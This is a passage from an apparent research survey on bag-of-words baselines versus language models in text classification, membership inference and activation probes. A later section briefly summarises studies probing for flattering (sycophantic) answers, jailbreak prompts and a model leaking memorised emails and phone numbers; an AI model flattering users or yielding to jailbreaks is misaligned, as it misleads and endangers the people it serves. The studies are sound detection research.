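| 20 Newsgroups | 20 discussion groups | 89.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 | 0.6 |
| WOS-5736 | 11 research fields | 91.2 | 90.5 | 91.9 | 0.7 |
| AG News | 4 news topics | 91.8 | 94.2 | 95.7 | 3.9 |
| Yelp reviews | positive or negative | 94.8 | 97.9 | 99.4 | 4.6 |
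| Ohsumed | 23 groups of diseases | 72.9 | 77.8 | 83.1 | 10.2 |
| SST-2 | positive or negative | 78.9 | 93.2 | 96.5 | 17.6 |
| SST-1 | 5 degrees of sentiment | 34.8 | 53.8 | 58.7 | 23.9 |
| TREC | 6 types of question | 68.8 | 95.5 | 96.1 | 27.3 |

On 20 Newsgroups and WOS-5736, the confidence intervals of the SVM and Llama 3.1 overlap. The gaps between the two models are largest on texts of a sentence or less. On Yelp reviews, which are much longer, the gap is only 4.6 points, even though the task is sentiment classification.

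Word order can't explain most of the gap on TREC, because in 2018 Shen and colleagues came within 1.4 points of Kim's CNN on this task by pooling word vectors, which ignores order. A TF-IDF classifier must learn what every word means from only about 6,000 questions of about ten words each, while pre-trained models already encode that "city" and "country" are both places. If the SVM fails on a small class, macro-F1 also makes it look worse than accuracy would.

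Averaged over all 22 datasets, Llama 3.1 beat the SVM by 11.3 points. RoBERTa, a smaller pre-trained model, had already beaten it by 8.0 points, which is most of that gain. Five of the datasets cover the same kind of task, labeling short film-review texts for sentiment, and two of them have exactly 10,662 texts each. Without these five datasets, Llama 3.1's average lead over the SVM is 9.3 points.

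Cunha and colleagues themselves report much smaller gains for large language models over the traditional methods, averaging about 7% and reaching at most 26%, on SST-1. These figures don't match their table as percentage points, because the largest gap there between the SVM and Llama 3.1 is 27.3, on TREC. They don't match as relative gains either, because going from 34.8 to 58.7 on SST-1 is a 69% improvement. The paper doesn't explain the calculation, so it is more reliable to use the scores.

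The choice of linear model matters, as it did in the 2019 tests of Adhikari and colleagues. On Reuters90, a set of news stories in 90 classes of very unequal size, the paper contrasts the SVM's score of 33.2 with an average of 41.5 for Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. But logistic regression on the same TF-IDF weights also scored 41.5, so the language models did no better on average than the stronger linear baseline.

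### What the extra points cost

Cunha and colleagues calculate that the large language models took on average 590 times as long to train and test as the traditional methods, and 8.5 times as long as the smaller pre-trained models. The difference in time and the gain in score varied widely between datasets. On 20 Newsgroups, Llama 3.1 took 51 times as long as the SVM and scored 0.6 points higher. On 335,018 Yelp reviews, it took 20 times as long and scored 12.7 points higher. On MPQA, whose opinion phrases are about three words long, the SVM finished in 0.6 seconds and Llama 3.1 in 78 minutes.

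For someone with a few thousand short texts to classify, a gain of 12.7 points, which is also the gain on MPQA, may be worth 78 minutes on one graphics processor. The ratio of the times matters more when the work is repeated, if a company retrains its classifier every night, for example.

### Why the SVM beat RoBERTa on 20 Newsgroups

The SVM's three-point lead over RoBERTa on 20 Newsgroups is surprising, because the SVM trailed RoBERTa by more than three points in the review by Galke and colleagues. RoBERTa scored 86.8 in both studies, while the SVM's score differed by more than six points.

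| | Cunha and colleagues | Galke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training posts | about 17,000 | 11,314 |
| Test posts | one-tenth of all posts, ten times | 7,532 later posts |
| Measure | macro-F1 | accuracy |
| Tokens that RoBERTa reads | 128 or 256 | 512 |
| Linear SVM on TF-IDF or single words | 89.8 | 83.4 |
| BERT | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| RoBERTa | 86.8 | 86.8 |

The measure can explain very little of the difference, since the 20 classes are about equally large, and the split probably matters more. Galke and colleagues trained on earlier posts and tested on later ones. If Cunha and colleagues assigned posts to the ten parts at random, as is usual, then replies from one discussion ended up in both training and test data. Such replies share names, signatures and quoted passages, which a classifier based on individual words can easily use. The SVM also had 50% more training posts and a choice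 of ten settings for its main parameter. RoBERTa received at most the first 256 tokens of a post, half as many as in the review.

But the larger training set and the shared discussions should also have helped RoBERTa, whose score did not change. The shorter input may have canceled the gain, although Llama 3.1 also read only 256 tokens and scored 90.4. Neither study changed these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

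Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, used a third version of the dataset, with headers and footers removed from the posts. Logistic regression with TF-IDF classified 67.3% of the posts correctly, compared with 83.7% in the review and a macro-F1 of 89.4 in the 2025 benchmark. The three models differ in other ways, but much of the success of simple classifiers on 20 Newsgroups probably comes from details in the headers and footers, such as addresses and signatures.

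### GPT-3 with a few examples

Prompted large language models beat TF-IDF classifiers on some tasks and lose to them on others. Galke and colleagues list accuracies, in percent, from another paper for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, when the prompt included 16 labeled examples per class.

| Classifier | R8 | R52 | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on single words | 97.49 | 94.70 | 76.36 |
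| GPT-3, 16 random examples per class | 91.58 | 91.56 | 89.15 |
| GPT-3, also asked for clues and reasoning | 97.60 | 96.19 | 90.03 |
| GPT-3, with chosen examples and a majority vote | 98.78 | 96.95 | 92.39 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 98.30 | 97.10 | 89.98 |

Given 32 labeled film reviews, GPT-3 beat an SVM trained on 7,108 reviews by almost 13 points. On the news topics of R8, it lost to the SVM by almost six points. GPT-3 had learned in pre-training which words people use to praise or criticize a film. It had to infer how the labelers separated related news topics, whereas the SVM could learn this from 5,485 labeled stories.

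Asking GPT-3 to list clues and reason from them before answering removed the deficit on R8. The best version also chose its examples by using a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the same task to find similar training texts. It therefore relied on all the training labels, so its result doesn't show what a prompted model can do with only a few labeled examples.

### Prompted models of 2026

Sada and colleagues compared a naive Bayes classifier on TF-IDF weights of words and bigrams with open models released well after GPT-3. The figures below are accuracies in percent. The prompted Qwen models received no examples. The fine-tuned Qwen model is much smaller than the prompted ones and assigns the label directly instead of generating text.

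| Classifier | 20 Newsgroups, no headers | AG News | Amazon, positive or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 71.2 | 89.1 | 88.2 |
| Qwen, 27 billion weights, prompted | 71.8 | 89.0 | 97.8 |
| Qwen, 397 billion weights, prompted | 66.4 | 84.8 | 98.0 |
| Qwen, 8 billion weights, fine-tuned | 76.3 | 93.3 | 97.2 |

Naive Bayes appears to tie with the smaller prompted model on both topic tasks, and a larger model did not help. The tie on AG News is doubtful because naive Bayes was scored on 2,000 articles and the prompted models on only 500. A later experiment sent the articles naive Bayes was unsure about to the language model, which requires predictions from both on the same articles. There, naive Bayes alone got 85.6% and the language model 88.8%. The prompted model was therefore probably about three points ahead on the same articles, but 500 articles are too few to establish a difference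 that small.

Sada and colleagues also held naive Bayes back by training it on only 10,000 texts from each of AG News and Amazon. Zhang and colleagues' n-gram TF-IDF classifier, trained on the full sets, had reached 92.4% on AG News and 91.5% on Amazon, though the Amazon score is still six points below those of the prompted models.

The researchers suspected that the language models had seen the Amazon reviews during pre-training, so they added a set of financial news posts labeled bearish, bullish or neutral. Naive Bayes classified 81.7% correctly, the 27-billion-parameter model 73.0% and the 397-billion-parameter model 63.6%. They concluded that naive Bayes does better than the language models when contamination is less likely. But the two tasks also differ in how much the labels depend on the people who assigned them. Almost anyone can tell a happy customer from an unhappy one, while the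 boundary between "neutral" and "bullish" depends on the labelers' judgment, and only naive Bayes was trained on their labels. The result is therefore good evidence that training on labels helps, but only weak evidence that the models had memorized Amazon reviews.

Bug reports show the same pattern. Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026), in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, sorted reports about the Eclipse software into four severity levels. Two prompted language models with 7 and 8 billion weights had macro-F1 scores of 0.321 and 0.305, little better than the 0.25 expected from random guessing. Six TF-IDF classifiers scored between 0.430 and 0.489. After fine-tuning, the language models reached 0.485 and 0.526, while CodeBERT, a much smaller pre-trained model, reached 0.518. The study can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the prompted and fine-tuned versions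 also started from different checkpoints and ran on different software.

About 8% of the test reports were exact copies of training reports. Removing them lowered the TF-IDF scores by up to 0.031 and barely affected the language models, so the true gap is slightly wider than the published one. The master's thesis on which the paper builds had a more serious fault. Its code added one made-up correct prediction to the language models' results for every four real ones, which would raise an accuracy of 50% to (0.50 + 0.25)/1.25, or 60%. The published paper recomputed every score.

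Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested newer prompted models on a wider range of tasks. They took 24 recent papers and replaced each paper's method with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every possible answer. Without any labeled examples, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. Where the published method was trained on the paper's own labels, Jev did so on 4 of 38. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a similar model from OpenAI, fell into the same group as Jev (ahead of the published method, between it and a prompted language model, or behind both) on 41 of 45 test sets.

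The most common reason for a loss was a labeling rule that the label's name doesn't reveal. For example, "Incitement to Violence" in one hate-speech dataset also covers posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label in its literal sense, to 85 posts, while the annotators applied it to 150. A classifier trained on the annotators' labels can learn such a rule, and even a linear classifier can do so if particular words signal it.

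With 500 labeled examples and a validation set, a search for better questions closed a median of 72% of the gap between Jev and the published methods. Fine-tuning models such as RoBERTa on the same labels closed 59%, and fine-tuning an open model with 27 billion weights closed 97%. Prompting has therefore improved a great deal since GPT-3, but fine-tuning a large model is still more accurate when labels are available.

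### Library subjects and Polish safety labels

TF-IDF can still beat pre-trained models that have not been fine-tuned. In *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) used language models to generate 62,899 documents, each with a specified subject, form and register (level of formality). Bommarito then trained a logistic regression on the outputs of each frozen pre-trained encoder, as in the 2018 SentEval tests, and did the same with compressed TF-IDF vectors.

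TF-IDF ranked first of 25 configurations at recognizing register, with a macro-F1 of 0.636 against 0.601 for the best encoder. It ranked third at choosing among 21 subjects (0.869 against 0.889) and 14th at choosing among 133 forms (0.174 against 0.261). It processed 2,271 documents per second on a CPU, 19 times the rate of the best encoder on a GPU. GPT-5.6-luna, prompted without examples, scored 0.586 on subjects.

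Machine-written text, such as the SHELF documents, may favor classifiers that count words. The name of the subject appears in 23% of SHELF documents and 9% of passages from real books. Deleting words related to the labels lowered subject classification scores by about 3.4 points but hardly changed the ranking of the models. Fine-tuning the encoders would probably have raised their scores too.

A classifier also has to handle texts unlike its training data. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) fine-tuned HerBERT, a Polish model the size of BERT, to detect hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Their baseline was a logistic regression on TF-IDF weights of words, word pairs and short character sequences, so it captured some local word and character order.

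| Texts | Logistic regression, macro-F1 | HerBERT, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation texts, similar to the training data | 0.868 | 0.911 |
| 520 new prompts, mostly requests for help with crimes | 0.462 | 0.496 |

Both models lost about 0.41 on the new prompts, and HerBERT's lead shrank slightly, though pre-training might be expected to help more with unfamiliar wording. The second row is not very reliable, because only four of the 520 prompts count as vulgar, yet that category makes up a fifth of the macro-F1 score. The result also depends heavily on the threshold above which a model flags a text. With thresholds fitted on part of the new prompts, HerBERT scored 0.699, but those thresholds made it flag every harmless text as criminal. The baseline's thresholds were not adjusted in this way.

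Micro-F1 is no better here, because 97% of the new prompts concern crime. A program that labels every prompt "crime" scores 0.910, well above the logistic regression (0.642) and HerBERT (0.778) at the thresholds used in the table.

### A bag of words written by a language model

A language model can also build a simple classifier. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the names of the four AG News classes and a list of the 2,000 most frequent words. Without seeing any articles, Claude wrote the weights of four small networks directly, with no training. For comparison, the researchers trained the same networks from random weights on labeled articles. The table shows accuracy in percent.

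| Network | Written by Claude, no labels | Trained on 100 labels | Trained on 10,000 labels | Written, then trained on 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 84.5 | 63.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| fastText | 83.2 | 63.1 | 86.5 | 87.1 |
| CNN | 83.9 | 45.4 | 84.3 | 86.2 |
| Transformer | 83.7 | 49.5 | 84.5 | 86.0 |

The four networks Claude wrote are within 1.3 points of one another, and the most accurate is the simplest, which has 8,012 weights, roughly one for each pair of word and class. The CNN and the Transformer gain nothing partly because Claude worked from a word list without any articles, so it had little reason to encode anything but which words go with which topic. When the networks learned from 10,000 labeled articles instead, the bag of words and fastText beat the CNN and the Transformer by about two points, so word order didn't help models of this size much there either.

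The bag-of-words classifier whose weights Claude wrote is about as accurate on AG News as some prompted large language models. The five models that Sada and colleagues prompted without examples scored between 83.2% and 89.0%, although this was on 500 articles instead of the full test set of 7,600. A table of word scores can therefore hold much of what a prompted model has learned about these four topics. When labels are scarce, Claude's weights are also a far better starting point for training than random ones. With 100 labeled articles, the classifier reached 84.7% from Claude's weights and 63.6% from random ones. Starting from random weights, it would have needed about 4,200 labeled articles to match Claude's weights.

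## 2024 to 2026: Bag-of-words classifiers used to check other evaluations

The comparisons described so far usually tested a bag-of-words classifier against another model at labeling texts. Since 2024, researchers have also used such classifiers to check experiments that try to determine something about a language model, such as whether a particular text was in its training data.

To test a method for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, a researcher collects one group of texts from that data and another from outside it, then measures how well the method tells them apart. A blind baseline is a classifier that receives only the texts, never the model. If it separates the groups just as well, a high score for the method doesn't show that the method extracted anything from the model, because differences between the texts could explain the score. The fastText classifiers that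 predicted inference labels from the hypothesis alone worked on the same principle.

### How membership inference works

Membership inference is the task of telling whether a text was in a model's training data. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members. A reliable method could show that a company trained a model on copyrighted books, private records or benchmark questions.

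Many methods start from the model's loss on the text:

loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and p is the probability the model gives each token based on the ones before it. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss suggests that a text was in the training data. But a text full of stock phrases has a low loss even in a model that wasn't trained on it. Newer methods try to correct for this, for example by comparing the loss with another model's or by using only the least probable tokens.

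Researchers report two main measures. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The other measure is the share of members a method correctly flags at a fixed false-positive rate. At a rate of 5%, the method wrongly flags 5% of non-members, and guessing would also flag 5% of members.

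The cleanest test would split a collection of texts at random, train a model on one half, and see whether the method can tell the halves apart. Training a large language model just for this costs too much, and many companies don't publish their training data. Researchers therefore took models that were already trained and sorted texts into likely training data and unseen data, usually by date. A page written after a model's training cutoff can't have been in its training data, while an old Wikipedia page very likely was.

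### Eight datasets and their blind baselines

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight such datasets with three simple methods:

- A bag-of-words classifier learned from 80% of the members and non-members, and they scored it on the other 20%. Without this separation, it could have succeeded by memorizing the members' exact words. Because some datasets are small, they combined the results of a 10-fold cross-validation.
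- A date rule extracted the dates in a text and guessed "member" if they all fell before a cutoff.
- A search found n-grams that were much more common among members, and labeled a new text a member if it contained any of them.

In the table, "5% FPR" and "1% FPR" stand for the share of members caught at that false-positive rate.

| Dataset | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best published method | Blind baseline |
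|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | event pages from 2023 on | 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | books that GPT-3 had memorized | books first published from 2023 on | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | articles from before March 2020 | articles from after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | research papers from before July 2020 | papers from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
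| arXiv, all months | papers from before March 2023 | papers from March 2023 | 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month | papers from February 2023 | papers from March 2023 | 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | English image captions | captions translated into English | 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | old books put online before February 2019 | old books put online later | 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

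The first six datasets have a gap in time between the groups. Dates in the text are the most obvious clue, but vocabulary changes too, even within a month. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a term linked to a conference deadline that month.

In the last two datasets, the groups came from different sources or procedures. Both groups in the Gutenberg dataset contained only books published between 1850 and 1910, but the website had meanwhile changed the links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html", and the blind method could use such details. In LAION-MI, the non-members' captions came from a translation program that never produced certain characters found in human-written captions.

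The blind baselines lead by less than one point on three datasets, which is effectively a tie. On BookMIA, the bag-of-words AUC fell to 0.803, below the best published method, when Das and colleagues put all of each author's books in either the training or the test part. On Gutenberg, a blind method that used only the books' text caught 16.6% of members, slightly fewer than the published method. These scores are still far above guessing, so members and non-members differ in ways that have nothing to do with the model.

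### The same test on random splits

In the same week, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reported similar results for six datasets, two of which came from Meeus's earlier work. They used a random forest of 500 very shallow decision trees on word counts. Its AUC ranged from 0.60 on abstracts of research papers to 0.99 on WikiMIA, where the most useful words were years such as "2014" and "2023". The AUC was also nearly perfect on Gutenberg books. Removing the first and last tenth of each book, which contain text added by the website, lowered it only to 0.89. The remaining clues included old spellings such as "mediæval".

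They then ran the same classifier on the Pile, a public text collection with a randomly selected test set. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55 on all seven parts tested, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, as it should be when the split is random.

The membership inference methods also did poorly on random splits. Meeus and colleagues ran eleven of them on Pythia, a model trained on the Pile, and every AUC was between 0.47 and 0.54. Min-K%++, which had the best published AUC on WikiMIA (0.839), scored between 0.49 and 0.53. The difference in models may explain part of the drop, but much of the earlier success most likely came from differences between the member and non-member texts.

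Meeus and colleagues considered four ways to test membership inference properly, each with a drawback:

- **Random test sets.** These work only if a developer has set one aside, and web texts often overlap. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word runs in the Pile's Wikipedia test articles also occur in its training set. Removing overlapping test texts can create a new bias, because the ones that remain are unusual. After strict removal, the bag-of-words AUC rose to 0.78 on medical papers and 0.86 on program code.
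- **Planted sequences.** Developers can add unique artificial texts to the training data and keep similar ones out. For a model called CroissantLLM, the best membership method had an AUC of 0.54 when each planted text occurred 10 times in training and 0.70 when it occurred 1,000 times. The bag-of-words classifier also got 0.54. Membership methods can therefore work when a model has memorized something, but natural texts are rarely so unusual or repeated so often.
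- **Fine-tuning.** Researchers can fine-tune an existing model on a random half of a small dataset. The results may not apply to pre-training on far more text.
- **Texts close to the cutoff.** Comparing papers from just before and just after the end of the training data lowered the bag-of-words AUC from 0.69 to 0.53. This requires knowing the cutoff date and having many texts from around it.

*CheckMIABench* (2026) uses copies of a model saved partway through training. Data used before a copy was saved are members, and data used afterward are non-members. The two groups should be alike because the developers had shuffled the data, but the benchmark still includes blind baselines as a check. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches members and non-members on text quality, dates and vocabulary.

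Using more recent texts does not solve the problem. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) reports that a blind baseline reached an AUC of 0.999 on WikiMIA-24, a newer version of WikiMIA, compared with 0.998 for the best published method. On WikiMIA-hard, another variant, the published method did better, with an AUC of 0.640 against the baseline's 0.577.

### Labeled examples give the baseline an advantage

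Many membership methods use no labeled examples, while the bag-of-words baseline trains on 80% of the benchmark and is tested on the rest. The comparison between the two scores on WikiMIA, 94.7% and 43.2%, is therefore uneven. The baseline also isn't a usable membership detector, because what it learned about years in Wikipedia pages would be useless for other texts or for a model with a different cutoff.

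The objection matters less because the baseline is meant to show how far the texts alone can separate the groups, not to be the better detector. Labeled examples are a legitimate way to find that out. Some blind baselines also need no labels. The date rule caught 52.3% of WikiMIA's members at a 5% false-positive rate, more than the best published method. On the papers from all months, Das and colleagues guessed "member" if a paper cited only work from before 2022, which caught 10.6% of members with no false positives.

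But a blind baseline's high score doesn't prove that a particular method's success was spurious, because a method without labels may not have used the differences that the baseline learned. Showing that the success was spurious takes a further test, such as running the method on a random split, as Meeus and colleagues did.

One such test avoids the labeled-data problem. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same method to a second model whose training data included none of the test data. Any success on the second model must come from the data, so only accuracy above that level counts as evidence about the original model. A suitable second model is not always available. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) instead checks whether the blind classifier's scores correlate with the method's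 own scores. If the blind classifier does well and the scores agree, the method has probably picked up the same differences.

### A model can leak data even when the blind baseline wins

*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) repeated the blind test and got an AUC of 0.970 on WikiMIA and 0.646 on MIMIR, a dataset built from the Pile's random split. Maricato considers MIMIR free of differences over time, since the date rule got only 0.556 there. Still, 0.646 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, possibly because MIMIR's builders had removed overlapping non-members, a step that Meeus and colleagues found had biased the dataset's program code.

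Maricato then tested methods that give the model the beginning of a document and examine many sampled continuations. Adding their scores to the blind classifier on MIMIR raised its AUC by at most 0.016, and the confidence interval included zero. Measuring this gain is more informative than comparing the two AUCs, because a method can score below the blind classifier and still add information that the texts don't contain.

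The sampling methods added nothing measurable on average, but the model had memorized some of the documents. Maricato took 500 Pile documents that contained an email address or telephone number, gave a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights the text just before it, and sampled 32 continuations for each. For 83 documents (16.6%), at least one continuation contained the exact address or number, which the model did not produce when given the beginning of an unrelated document. A blind classifier can't reproduce these details because it never received them. Average membership scores for a whole benchmark can therefore miss a serious leak that affects a minority of documents.

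When a blind baseline succeeds, the benchmark's two groups differ in their texts, so a high score on the benchmark is poor evidence of memorization, though the model may still have memorized some of the texts. When a blind baseline fails, the groups may still differ in ways that another baseline would detect. On LAION-MI, for example, Emelyanov and colleagues used features of the images and caught 1.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, no better than guessing, while Das and colleagues caught 8.9% using the captions.

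### Activation probes and the words of the prompt

Each layer of a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as the model processes a text. An activation probe is a small classifier, often linear, that uses these numbers to predict some property of the text or of the model's behavior. The method resembles the probing tasks that Conneau and colleagues ran on sentence vectors in 2018. Developers can use probes to flag dangerous conversations with very little extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway. Researchers also use them to argue that a model represents a concept such as harm internally.

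That argument needs a text-only baseline, because the words of the prompt alone may be enough to predict the label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) subtracts the strongest baseline's score from the probe's and counts only the difference as evidence of information inside the model. One of its baselines is a logistic regression on TF-IDF weights of words and bigrams. The labeled-data objection is weak here, because the probe and the baseline can train on the same labeled texts.

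In one case a probe clearly outperformed the bag-of-words classifier. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognize conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as a request for medical advice. They trained on about 8,000 conversations written by GPT-4o and tested on six quite different datasets, including doctors' reports and social media posts. A probe on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights had an average AUC of 0.916, while an SVM on TF-IDF weights, trained on the same conversations, did far worse.

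This was a difficult test for the SVM because its training and test texts had quite different vocabularies. McKenzie and colleagues had also removed training texts dominated by telltale words like "minor", which a bag-of-words classifier had relied on. Such words could also affect the probe, which flagged a question about leaving through an emergency exit to pick up a food delivery, but not the same question without the word "emergency".

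The probe's advantage over TF-IDF shows that the activations contain information about the label in a form that a very small classifier can use on unfamiliar texts. It doesn't show that the probe found something absent from the text. Like a graph built from a text, activations can't contain more information about the label than their sources, here the prompt and the model's weights. In the same study, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model given only the text did about as well as the probe or better.

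How much a probe improves on a bag-of-words classifier depends on the concept. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, trained probes on Qwen 2.5 7B, transferred them to other models without new labels, and compared them with TF-IDF classifiers. The table gives the AUC. In the last two columns, the texts in the two classes (harmful and harmless, or positive and negative) have similar vocabularies.

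| Concept | TF-IDF | Probe on the original model | Probe transferred to a smaller Qwen | TF-IDF, matched vocabulary | Transferred probe, matched vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.831 | 0.969 |
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.706 | 0.852 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.828 | 0.778 |
| Moderation | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.725 | 0.767 |

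The probe on the original model is the fairest comparison because it involves no transfer. It scored 0.14 higher than TF-IDF on sentiment and 0.07 higher on toxicity. The two were nearly level on detecting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and on moderation (detecting content that breaks usage rules). Jailbreak prompts evidently contain very distinctive words. When Lee and Kondor removed every test text containing one of the 50 most predictive words, no jailbreak prompts were left.

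Lee and Kondor attribute the large gap on sentiment to phrases such as "not bad", which a bag of words can't interpret. But their baseline included bigrams, so it could use "not bad" as a feature. Much of the probe's lead may instead come from what the model learned about words in pre-training, since in earlier studies, averaged word vectors also beat TF-IDF on the same film reviews.

In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), TF-IDF classifiers scored 0.976 to 0.987 on a broad safety test but only 0.535 to 0.567 on closely matched pairs of prompts. A drop is expected because matching removes the clues that TF-IDF uses, but the drop also depends on the training data. When the training data included matched pairs, text-only classifiers scored 0.865 to 0.955 on such pairs. In the direct comparison, adding activations then gave no measurable improvement.

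Other comparisons fall between these extremes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained a text-only classifier and probes of the models' activations on the same 450 prompts, then tested them on a separate set of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. The text-only classifier got an AUC of 0.640, and the probes got between 0.71 and 0.87. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) had classifiers choose among ten emotions. A TF-IDF classifier was right 54.6% of the time, and a probe on the model's word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, was right 54.5% of the time. The best probe on a later layer reached 63.6%, so the model's layers added about nine percentage points.

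If a probe uses a model's answer, its text-only baseline should use the answer too. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) did this when testing whether a probe could detect answers that flatter the user. A TF-IDF baseline on the answers came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe's AUC for Google's Gemma and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama. Most of what the probes detected was therefore already in the wording of the answers.

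*Why2Speak* (2026) compared probes on a model's activations with a TF-IDF classifier at predicting whether the model would decide to intervene. The probes barely beat TF-IDF before the model wrote out its reasoning, but beat it by a wide margin afterwards. However, the TF-IDF classifier received only the prompt, while the later activations also depended on the written reasoning. Some of the probes' lead may therefore come from text that the baseline lacked. Training a TF-IDF classifier on both the prompt and the reasoning would show how much.

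## How to run and read a baseline comparison

Complaints about weak baselines are older than neural text classifiers. In 2009 Armstrong and colleagues surveyed ten years of papers on document retrieval, the task of ranking documents by how well they match a search query. They found no evidence that retrieval had got better, even though the papers kept reporting improvements, and they put much of the blame on comparisons with weak older methods.

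### Weak baselines in retrieval and recommendation

Almost ten years later, Jimmy Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, found the same habit in papers on neural retrieval. Lin tuned two old methods on Robust04, a collection of news articles with 250 search topics. BM25 scores a document by the query words it contains, weighted much as in TF-IDF. RM3 adds words from the best-matching documents to the query and searches again. For BM25 alone, Lin tried all 760 combinations of its two settings. The best neural model in one recent paper had an average precision of 0.297, and the tuned RM3 matched it. The best in another had 0.272, and RM3 reached 0.299. Lin suspected that the main cause was unequal tuning, since researchers who tune a baseline carefully only shrink the lead of their own method.

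Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, checked how common weak baselines were in 109 papers with results on Robust04. A third of the papers used a baseline that scored below the median system in the 2004 competition that produced the collection. In 60% of the papers, even the best result was below RM3 with its default settings, and the highest score dated from 2009. They then combined five neural models with a tuned RM3. Four made no significant difference, and the fifth raised average precision from 0.303 to 0.315. A gain over a weak baseline can disappear over a strong one because the new model and the stronger baseline may use the same clues.

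Recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users, had similar problems. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach collected 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven, and simple tuned methods often beat six of those. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone beat a neural model with attention by a wide margin. In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

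Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also describe how weak baselines spread. Researchers often compare a new neural method only with earlier neural methods. If those earlier methods had beaten only weak baselines, researchers can keep reporting progress without anyone checking whether a simple method would do better. Much the same happened with the graph-based text classifiers that came after TextGCN.

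Incentives help explain why this continues. According to *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, reviewers value technical novelty, so authors stress new architectures even when the gain comes from elsewhere. Its main example is a study by Melis and colleagues, who found that better tuning explained a series of gains that earlier papers had credited to new network designs. Plain LSTMs, a design hardly changed since 1997, performed best. Lin quotes Sculley and colleagues, who similarly complained in 2018 that research culture rewards beating benchmarks when the goal of science is knowledge.

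Conferences have responded slowly. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave its 2023 conference the theme "Reality Check", and the call for papers, *Main Conference* (2022), invited work on how reliably leaderboard scores compare competing models. The theme drew 110 of the 4,559 direct submissions, according to ACL's report on the conference (2023). Lin and colleagues' comparison of SVMs with BERT on legal texts appeared under this theme. *Position* (2025) points out that machine learning conferences still have no official way to correct a flawed paper, and proposes that they set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track.

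### Running the comparison

To test whether a new network classifies texts better than a bag of words, a researcher should train and test both models on the same texts, with the same classes. Galke and colleagues excluded many papers from their review because those papers used different train-test splits, fewer classes or less training data. For example, one network's published accuracy of 96.5% on 20 Newsgroups came from a version of the dataset with four classes instead of 20.

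The baseline and the network should receive the same text, including headers, signatures and the ends of long documents. If the network can read only 512 tokens, the researcher should report how many documents are longer.

Validation data, the labeled texts that researchers set aside for choosing settings, can also make a comparison unfair. Lin and colleagues note that people usually add these texts back to the training set before training the final linear model. With BERT, they often use them only to choose settings and decide when to stop training, so BERT learns from fewer labeled texts. The simplest remedy is to choose the settings and number of epochs first, then retrain both models on the training and validation texts combined.

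Equal tuning is harder to define. *Show Your Work* (2019) warns that more intensive tuning can by itself improve a score, and recommends reporting the best validation score one should expect after each number of trials. If F(v) is the share of possible settings that score v or less, the chance that the best of n random trials scores v or less is

F(v)ⁿ

and the expected best score follows from that. When scores vary between settings roughly like a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best of 5 trials lies about 1.2s above the average and the best of 35 about 2.1s. With s at half a point, a model that gets 35 trials gains almost half a point over an equally good model that gets five.

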